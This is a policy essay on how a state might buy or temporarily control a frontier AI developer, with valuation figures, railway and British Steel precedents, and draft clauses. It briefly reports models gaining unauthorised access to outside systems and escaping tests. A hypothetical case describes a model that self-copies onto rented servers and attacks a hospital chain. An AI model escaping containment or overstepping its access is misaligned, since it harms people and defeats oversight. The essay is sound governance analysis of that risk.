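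A buyer that took the weights without the compute contracts would have nothing to run them on. The main suppliers also compete with Anthropic, own shares in it and use its models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes the company's warning that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". To move to another supplier, a buyer would need a new contract, the software Anthropic spent years building to spread its work across four families of chips, and the engineers who maintain that software.

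Anthropic's computing arrangements are slowly becoming more like a railway's works. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that partners build and run for it. The first of these opened in 2026. Rent under the plan's five-year leases comes to $125.2 billion, according to Forlini. Some power and data centre arrangements last 20 years, and some planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations. Unlike model weights, these facilities can't be carried off on a portable drive, but they belong to the landlords and developers, so the government would have to buy them separately or inherit the lease.

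### Data, customers and contracts

Anyone can collect much of the text that developers use for training. The more distinctive data comes from how people use the models. Since 2025 Anthropic has trained on the conversations of individual users who allow it. A government that bought the company would own a large archive of its citizens' private conversations, and many users would probably withdraw their permission or stop using the service. The purchase could therefore reduce the data's value. Business customers, especially foreign ones, would have similar worries about their secrets.

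Anthropic's customers can leave more easily than railway passengers, who had no contract but usually had no other railway to use. Kahn reports that about 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, signed contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than the $11.6 billion the company had taken in the previous quarter.

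The customer base is also concentrated. Five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, and nearly half of all sales went through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. A state that bought the company would depend on those three companies for computing power and access to customers.

### What Anthropic would cost under the four price rules

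Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). That valuation is about $283 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The four pricing rules that legislatures have used give very different prices for the same company.

| Price rule | Figures and assumptions | Price |
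|---|---|---|
| 25 years' purchase | Average net profit over recent years, which is negative | Nothing |
| 25 years' purchase, most favourable version | Operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $97 billion |
| Then value | Two years of buying equipment at the rate of early 2026, with no wear | About $2 billion |
| Net investment | $141 billion raised before the share sale, less $131 billion unspent | About $10 billion |
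| Market value | Price of the first public share sale | $1.5 trillion |

The highest price for the electricity company in the earlier example was about three and a half times the lowest. Anthropic's market value is about 750 times its "then value".

#### A multiple of profit

*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, including a $34 billion accounting charge. It lost another $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including a $94 billion charge for an adjustment to its financing agreements. Neither charge used up cash, but without them the company would still have lost about $8 billion in 2025 and $10 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A formula that sets the purchase price at 25 times earnings therefore gives no usable price for either period.

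A price based on operating profit, which excludes financing charges, depends on the quarter used. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss in the third, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes to extra computing capacity bought at short notice. The formula price, which is quarterly profit multiplied by four and then by 25, therefore fell from $97 billion to nothing in three months. If Anthropic had not bought the extra capacity, and its sales had not suffered, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion, giving a price of $443 billion. Owners facing a purchase at a multiple of profit would have a strong incentive to stop training new models just before the date.

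Under the 1844 Act, Anthropic could have refused a price of zero and gone to arbitration over its prospects, which make up almost all of its value. The arbitrator would probably set a price near the market price, which is what investors would stand to lose. For the formula alone to produce $1.5 trillion, the company would need an annual profit of $60 billion.

#### Then value and net investment

The $2 billion estimate for then value is probably high, because Anthropic was a smaller company when it bought the older equipment. The estimate covers the computers and fittings that Anthropic owns, but not the weights, the methods, the customers or anything on lease. The physical works were most of what a council wanted from a tramway, but under the same rule the owners of an AI developer would receive payment only for its equipment and would have to hand over the model for nothing.

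Net investment is harder to calculate, because the 1920 Act was written for dams, whose costs an engineer could list. The $10 billion estimate relies on Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic has spent very little of the money it raised. Treating all computing costs as investment and writing them off over a year would give a similar figure, about $11 billion on the books at any time, if each quarter's costs matched the second quarter's $5.6 billion. Writing them off over three years would triple that.

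Under both rules, the owners would keep the company's cash. This would be about $212 billion ($131 billion plus the proceeds of the share sale), far more than the government would pay for the business.

#### Market value and the federal budget

If the federal government bought Anthropic at its market value of $1.5 trillion, it would also get the company's cash, so the business itself would cost about $1.3 trillion. But the government would have to raise the full $1.5 trillion first. It spent about $7 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year and borrowed about $1.8 trillion of that, so the purchase would nearly double a year's borrowing. The price is seven and a half times the $200 billion that Congress devotes to research and development, according to Schneier on Security.

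If the government borrowed at 4.5 per cent, the interest would be $67.5 billion a year, almost exactly Anthropic's annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Gladstone's critics argued over whether railway profits would cover the interest on a purchase, whereas here the interest would take almost all of the company's revenue, leaving almost nothing to pay for computing.

The loan would buy the government a company that investors thought was worth the price, and taxpayers might gain if revenue kept growing quickly. But investors disagreed about the price from the start. Some had predicted a value of $2.4 trillion, whereas Will Hobbs, the chief investment officer of the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that $1.5 trillion was "too rich for our tastes". CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose on their first day.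 The price also depends on the company having private owners who keep the staff and the customers. If the government expected to lose many of both by buying the company, it would be paying for value that the purchase would destroy.

Buying ordinary shares would not give a state control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust that chooses most of the directors. Neither the founders' share nor the trust's carries any right to profits, so both would be worth nothing if the price were based on profits. A law would have to transfer both shares to the state explicitly.

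Buying one company would not give a state control of frontier AI either. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Buying both companies at these prices would cost $2.75 trillion and leave Google DeepMind and xAI in private hands.

### How a developer differs from a railway

The most important difference is that AI developers change much faster than railways did. A new railway in 1844 would still be doing much the same job 21 years later, when the state could first buy it. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed 21 years before 2026. If the same waiting period had begun when Anthropic was founded in 2021, the state could not buy the company until 2042. The 1844 Act's three-year average of profits would also be a poor guide to the value of a company whose revenue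 can grow 13-fold in one year.

Still, an option over the whole company would keep its value longer than one over a particular model, because a company can outlast its products. Railways replaced their engines many times without losing their traffic. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, when Mowshowitz thought its models were going through a rough patch, though that was slower than the quarter before, when revenue more than doubled. Anthropic has also signed 20-year power contracts, so it expects somebody to want the electricity in the 2040s.

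An AI developer can also move abroad, a risk Parliament did not face with the Great Western Railway. A developer's weights can cross a border in hours and its researchers in a day. Manus, a Chinese start-up that builds AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry began reviewing the deal the following month, after the company had left.

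A frontier developer would find moving much harder than Manus did, because it needs huge numbers of chips and the US government controls their export. Anthropic would leave behind contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly with American suppliers, and would have to find equivalent power and data centres elsewhere. The Cairo Review suggests that the cloud companies could become something like regulators, and notes reports that Amazon alerted officials to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. A government can therefore put pressure on a developer through suppliers that cannot easily move. New companies could start abroad, because they have no data centres to abandon.

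Foreign competition limits what a government can demand even from a developer that stays in the country. If Parliament had cut fares between London and Birmingham too far, no foreign railway could have taken the passengers, but a Chinese developer can serve American customers over the internet or give away a model for them to run on their own computers. The Cairo Review argues that each increase in Washington's leverage over American developers makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive to users who fear sudden restrictions. A purchase option that discouraged American investment could therefore weaken the companies it covered without reducing the world's supply of powerful models.

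The same rivalry can support the case for public control. If a few months' lead matters for national security, a government has a stronger reason to protect weights from theft and keep a failing developer out of foreign control. An option to buy at a fair price might also do little harm to investment. The danger comes mainly from rules that let the state buy at a low price, which would give investors a reason to fund a competitor elsewhere.

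No AI developer has the kind of route monopoly that worried James Morrison. Customers can send the same question to several models, and businesses often do, so a state that bought Anthropic would own one of several competitors.

The closest equivalent to a railway's route is further down the supply chain, in the data centres, power supply and chipmaking machines that AI developers depend on. Data centres need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity, and a power station or grid upgrade can take years. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. These assets are fixed, expensive and slow to copy, so the railway comparison suits them better than it suits the developers who rent them. The comparison is still imperfect. In 2024 xAI built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days, and a developer refused power in one state can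 look for it in another.

Harm before the purchase date counts least against the comparison with railways, though it sounds like the gravest difference. High railway fares did damage gradually, and a later government could lower them. An AI system might do irreversible damage long before the state could buy its developer. No purchase date would have prevented the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, according to Nolan, in which its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests.

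Britain's Parliament regulated railway safety separately from its option to buy railways. It created an inspectorate in 1840, four years before it reserved the right to buy any lines, and the inspectors could start work without the 21-year wait that applied to purchases. An AI purchase option would likewise need safety rules alongside it from the first day. To stop a dangerous model in an emergency, officials would need authority over the computers running it, and most of those would still belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft after the government had bought the developer.

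## The terms an AI purchase option would need

A step-in power lets the state run or direct a company for a time without buying it. The United States has such powers over failing banks and nuclear plants, and Britain created one for steelworks in April 2025. These powers matter for an AI purchase option because a model could do serious damage years before the purchase date, or while officials and owners were arguing about the price.

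### Powers to take control without buying

| Power | Trigger | Who takes control | For how long | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank receivership | Insolvency, or equity of 2 per cent of assets or less | FDIC | Until it sells or winds up the bank | Shareholders get whatever creditors leave |
| Atomic Energy Act, after revocation | The plant has lost its licence but the public still needs it | Nuclear regulator | As long as the regulator thinks necessary, or until a new licence takes effect | Just compensation for the use of the plant |
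| Atomic Energy Act, in an emergency | Congress declares war or a national emergency | Nuclear regulator | No fixed limit | Just compensation for damage |
| Britain's steel Act of 2025 | A plant may stop running, and a minister thinks it should continue | The minister | No end date | If the minister chooses |

The FDIC can take over a bank in a weekend partly because Congress set the terms in advance. The FDIC can move the business into a temporary "bridge bank", which it may run for two years, or up to five with extensions. Suppliers generally cannot cancel a contract just because the bank has failed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on Friday 10 March 2023, the FDIC had opened a bridge bank by Monday. It offered the staff 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay, and it sold most of the business before the end of the month.

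Since 2010 the largest American banks have also had to write resolution plans, which explain how they could fail without a public rescue. Regulators check these plans and can restrict a bank whose plan is inadequate. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight most important banks. An AI developer's plan might list where it keeps its model weights, which suppliers run them, and which engineers know how to shut a system down and restart it.

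If a company loses its licence to run a nuclear plant while its customers still need the electricity, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take possession of the plant and have it operated, under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. It must first consult whichever state or federal agency regulates the plant, and anyone affected can ask for a hearing, including on compensation. In a declared war or national emergency, the commission can also suspend licences, take back nuclear material and order any licensed plant to run, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency*. It does not appear to have used either power. It employs inspectors, not operating crews, so it would have to rely on the plant's own staff or borrow another company's.

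### How Britain took control of a steelworks

The British power is the newest of these and the only one to have led to a state purchase. Jingye, a Chinese company, bought British Steel out of insolvency in 2020. Its Scunthorpe works have the country's last two working blast furnaces, which are costly and difficult to restart if they cool. In March 2025 Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day, turned down a government offer of £500 million towards new furnaces, and began consulting staff on closure. Officials advised ministers that there was "no affordable solution". The government also had no budget or legal power to intervene, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026).

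Three days after that advice, officials learned that someone was cancelling or diverting orders of raw materials. On Saturday 12 April, Parliament met and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*. It lets a minister give directions to a steel company, but only to keep named assets in safe use. The directions can require the company to sign contracts, appoint managers or stay out of insolvency proceedings. If the company disobeys or might disobey, the minister can do anything the company could do with those assets and can enter the site by force. The company or its parent group then owes the government the cost. A manager who ignores a direction without a reasonable excuse risks two years in prison.

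The government immediately used the Act to bar Jingye's representatives from the site and cut off their access to the company's accounts, although Jingye still owned all the shares. Within ten days British Steel had secured enough supplies to keep both furnaces going, and it withdrew its redundancy plans. By the end of January 2026 ministers had issued 17 instructions.

Getting out was much harder. The National Audit Office found that the government had spent £377 million by then, or about £1.3 million a day, and had intervened "without a clear exit strategy". The spending counted as a loan, but British Steel seemed unlikely to repay it. Production had missed its target almost every week, partly because of old equipment. But the intervention had prevented a sudden closure that officials thought could eliminate up to 10,000 jobs at the company and its suppliers.

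Parliament passed a second Act in July 2026, and ministers used it to nationalise British Steel, 15 months after they had taken control and before they had settled a price. A minister told the Commons that the government would appoint an independent valuer in the autumn to decide what Jingye was due, which "could be nil" (Hansard's *British Steel* (2026)). Jingye demanded full compensation for its losses and began consultations under an investment treaty, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

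### Why temporary control suits a sudden danger

Temporary control has a clear advantage in an emergency because officials can act first and argue about money later. They can also take over only the dangerous part of the business. Three months of Anthropic's computing in mid-2026, for example, cost less than 0.5 per cent of the company's value that November. If the alarm proves false, the government can hand back what it took, which is much easier than selling a company it has just bought.

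The existing powers would need some changes to work for AI. Congress and Parliament wrote the nuclear and steel powers mainly to keep a plant running, but officials may urgently need to turn an AI model off. Hospitals and banks may also depend on the same developer's other models. A law for AI would therefore have to let officials stop one system while keeping another running, and it would have to bind the cloud companies that own the computers these systems run on.

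Temporary control also gives the state no lasting say in how the company is run. If the danger comes from how the owners run it, that danger may return when they regain control, which is the main reason to attach a right to buy.

### What the published proposals cover

Published proposals supply only some of the terms that an AI purchase option would need. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge outlined a system of AI regulation based on computing power, and a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies (Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argue for preparing to regulate before deciding whether to (Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*). Neither work proposes a purchase option, but both contain terms that could be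 used in one.

| Clause | Choices from published proposals | Choices inferred from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies | A computing threshold (Belfield); a definition that a regulator updates (Winter and Bullock) | A list of names; a separate unit within a larger group |
| Trigger | A stated condition, such as a capability (Winter and Bullock); rejection by the markets (Schneier) | A date; a serious safety breach; insolvency |
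| What the state buys | The whole company (Schneier, Ackerman) | The weights alone; the computing contracts |
| Price | Almost nothing (Ackerman) | A multiple of profit; then value; net investment; an appraisal |
| Who votes the money | None | The legislature at the time; a standing fund |
| Staff and security | Security levels for weights (Belfield); a reserve of outside experts (Winter and Bullock) | Extra pay for staff who stay |
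| Afterwards | A public-private project (Belfield) | Return, resale or permanent state ownership, with a deadline |

### Which companies, and what trigger

A computing threshold is easy to check, and in 2024 it looked likely to cover only the five or ten largest companies. Belfield warned that his scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, which was already happening at Anthropic by 2026.

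Winter and Bullock would let a regulator define frontier models and keep the definition up to date. They point to a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later DeepSeek released R1, built on a model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A flexible definition makes sense for deciding who must file reports, but it is harder to accept for deciding which companies the state may buy, and investors would want the legislature to settle that. A list of named companies would give them certainty, but it would exclude all new entrants.

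Google DeepMind poses a different problem because it is part of Alphabet. Unless the law defined the AI business in advance, the state might have to buy either the search engine as well or a laboratory that could not run alone. Parliament faced this problem with railways that partly predated its 1844 Act. Requiring separate accounts would help, though some of the bookkeeping between the laboratory and its parent would be artificial.

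The trigger for a purchase option can be a date, as it was for railways and tramways. Everyone then knows when the state may act, and the legislature has time to find the money. But a date has no connection with danger, and owners may invest less as it approaches.

A capability trigger follows the danger more closely. For example, the law might apply once a model can break into a defended computer network without human help. The difficulty is settling who decides whether a model has reached that point. LawAI (2026) published sample wording for a different kind of trigger, which would bring an AI law into force once software could cheaply check which models the law covered, wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of those it did not. That error rate would be uncomfortable for a takeover, because officials who tested 300 harmless models a year could wrongly flag about three. LawAI also admits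 that nothing in its sample would force the Secretary of Commerce to declare that the condition had been met, so a government opposed to the law could delay it by withholding the declaration.

A safety breach, such as a false certificate or a model's unreported escape, is easier to prove than a capability. But using a breach as the trigger would give the company a reason to hide it, so the law would need inspectors and protection for employees who report problems. Insolvency is the simplest trigger to prove, and the company would probably be cheapest to buy then, but many of its best researchers may already have left.

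### What the state buys, and at what price

Buying only a model's weights would cost the state much less than buying the whole company. It might be enough to stop a foreign buyer from getting them from a bankrupt developer, but the state would still need computers to run the model.

Computing contracts therefore merit a separate clause, which could require each developer's cloud contracts to continue if the state took control, much as banking law stops suppliers from ending their contracts with a failed bank. Suppliers would charge more for accepting a customer they had not chosen, and they would want a public guarantee of payment.

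The price formulas used for railways, tramways and dams would pay a developer's owners far less than market value, which would invite years of litigation. An independent appraisal is therefore the most workable rule, but the legislature should settle two details beforehand.

An AI purchase option would need to specify who appoints the appraisers. In the British Steel case, the government chose to take the company first and appoint the valuer later, which gave its owner, Jingye, grounds to doubt the result. The American telegraph law of 1866 was fairer because it gave both sides a say in choosing the appraisers.

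Lawmakers would also need to decide what valuers should deduct. The House of Lords amended the steel nationalisation bill so that the valuer would take account of environmental and safety liabilities (Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*). An AI law could likewise deduct what the company owed to people its models had harmed. This would stop owners from receiving full price while the public took on those liabilities, although nobody may know the size of the claims for years.

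### Money, staff and security

Under the 1844 Act, the Treasury needed a new Act of Parliament before it could buy a railway, and Parliament never passed one. The same rule for AI would keep the decision with elected politicians but might make the option too slow to use in a crisis. A standing fund, like the one the FDIC fills with charges on banks, would be faster. It could not reasonably be large enough to buy a frontier developer, but it could be large enough to run part of one for six months. The legislature could therefore approve the cost of temporary control in advance and still vote on any purchase. In Britain the Treasury approved each payment to British Steel separately, which gave it some control over spending but left the company with no budget to plan around.

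Retention bonuses would be cheap by comparison. Paying $1 million to each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would cost $5.3 billion, about a third of 1 per cent of the company's market value. The money would not keep people who objected to working for the government or had already made enough to leave. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. These experts could help contain an incident but would struggle to replace the people who built the system.

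Security has to start before any takeover, because there is little point in taking control of weights that a thief already has. Belfield uses a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, whose top two levels involve help from intelligence agencies. In 2024 no developer had reached the third level, which is roughly what it takes to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. An option could require a particular level from the day it became law. This would cost the developer money and slow its research, since tight security makes it harder for researchers to share work.

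### What happens afterwards

An AI purchase option would need a deadline for ending temporary state control. In the British Steel case, the government had no deadline for returning, selling or buying the works, and at the existing rate its spending could have passed £1.5 billion in 2028. The law could return control of an AI developer to its owners automatically after a fixed period unless the legislature voted to buy it. The owners might then refuse to cooperate and wait for the deadline, so the regulator would need the power to attach safety conditions to the return.

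A state that bought a developer could resell it, keep it or merge it into something larger. Resale would recover some of the money but might return the technology to a similar owner. Belfield suggests gradually bringing separate frontier projects into one partnership of allied governments and companies, which he thinks would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies. Such a partnership would also concentrate a great deal of power. A government that kept a developer would need limits on its own use of the models. Winter and Bullock want officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and the purchase law could include that rule.

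### One incident under two designs

Calder is an invented AI developer worth $400 billion. In March 2031 one of its research models escapes from a security test, copies itself onto rented servers and disables a hospital chain's computers. The models Calder sells run on separate machines and behave normally. The company's value falls to $320 billion when the news comes out.

Suppose first that Congress has reserved a right to buy Calder at an appraised price from January 2037, with six months' notice and a separate vote on the money. Congress can't use the option in 2031, so officials can act only under whatever other laws they have. Even if the purchase date had already arrived, the research model could have kept running through the notice period. By 2037 Calder may have fixed the fault and be worth $900 billion, and Congress would have little reason to buy it. Or the incident may have ruined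 Calder, and its researchers may be working for rivals.

The second design gives the government control of the company for 90 days if government testers confirm that a model can escape from a standard test network and attack outside systems. Congress can extend that period once, to 180 days. Control then returns to the owners unless Congress votes to buy the company at an appraised price.

Calder reports the escape within a day, as the law requires, and government testers reproduce it on the third day. A controller takes over the research computers and orders the cloud suppliers to disconnect them, while Calder's service to customers continues. Calder's engineers, now on extra pay, trace the copies to servers belonging to three companies. Two are American and shut the copies down within hours. The third is abroad, so the controller can only ask it to do the same.

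The research computers cost $1 billion a month to rent, so 180 days of control cost the government about $6 billion, plus any other compensation a court awards Calder. Investors dislike the takeover, and Calder's value falls again, to $260 billion. The appraisers therefore have three possible prices.

| Date of valuation | Value | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the escape | $400 billion | The government bears all of it |
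| After news of the escape, before the takeover | $320 billion | Owners bear the loss from the escape, the government the loss from its own action |
| After the takeover | $260 billion | Owners bear all of it |

The middle date is the fairest, and it fits the American rule that a government cannot profit from a fall in value that its own purchase plans caused. It would be hard to apply if the two announcements came hours apart. In this case, Congress decides that $320 billion is too much, and Calder gets its computers back in September on the condition that government testers can watch its research models.

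The second design works better in this case, but only because Calder reported the escape and the testers could reproduce it. If Calder had hidden the incident, the copies might have spread for weeks. If the testers had been wrong, the government would have interrupted six months of Calder's research while its rivals kept working. A dated option would suit a slower problem better, such as a developer gradually gaining a monopoly, because the legislature would have years to prepare and would not have to prove an emergency.

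### The argument for building powers before using them

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They start from four assumptions. AI could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, within ten years. Nobody knows what form the risks and benefits will take. AI's military importance means it will need some government oversight. Competent institutions take years to build. If all four are right, a government that waits for certainty will have to act in a hurry without people who understand the technology.

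The essay concludes that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparation. That means collecting reports from developers, protecting whistleblowers, testing models, hiring experts and securing model weights. Most of this would place little burden on the companies. For example, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The essay argues that although much of the spending may be wasted, even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify it.

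Britain's experience at Scunthorpe supports part of this argument. Parliament could create a legal power in a day, but not a budget, an exit plan or a fair way to set the price.

A purchase option or a step-in power goes further than Winter and Bullock do. They deliberately leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Their reasoning about wasted money also does not apply to such powers, because an unnecessary testing office wastes only money, while a power to take over companies can do harm even if the emergency never comes.

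### Misuse, investment and disuse

The British steel Act shows how such a power could be misused, because the minister needs only to consider that a plant is at risk and that the public interest favours keeping it open. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticises the Act because Parliament does not scrutinise how ministers use these powers. An equally loose law for AI would let a president take over a developer that had criticised him. This would be harder if independent testers had to confirm the trigger, a judge had to review it within days and the power expired, though each safeguard would also slow the response to a real emergency.

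However, refusing to create a power does not guarantee that the government will hold back. In 2026 the American government had no specific power to stop an AI release, so it used export controls instead. After several developers disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests that summer, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next major incident. A narrow law can set limits on officials that a court can apply, but it would protect companies less if the government could still use its broader powers. Congress would need to restrict those powers at the same time.

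Jingye says that the loss of British Steel "spooked international investors", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese company demands compensation from UK over British Steel nationalisation* (2026). Jingye has an interest in saying so because it wants compensation, and the business was already losing money before the government intervened. But the possibility of receiving nothing would worry any investor. The compensation rule matters much more to investment than the existence of the power to take over a company. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the state will take over a $400 billion developer. The owners' expected loss is $400 million a year if they would lose 5 per cent of the developer's value in a takeover, and $8 billion a year if they would lose all of it.

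The last objection is that nobody would ever use an AI purchase option, as nobody used the British railway option or the American telegraph one. That was a failure for a purchase option meant to bring down prices, but an emergency power has not failed if there has been no emergency. It may still stop working without anyone noticing, because contracts change, engineers leave and developers move their weights to new data centres. Regulators make banks rewrite their resolution plans every few years for this reason. An AI regulator could go further and hold a yearly exercise with each developer, in which officials have to find the right machines and switch off a harmless test model.
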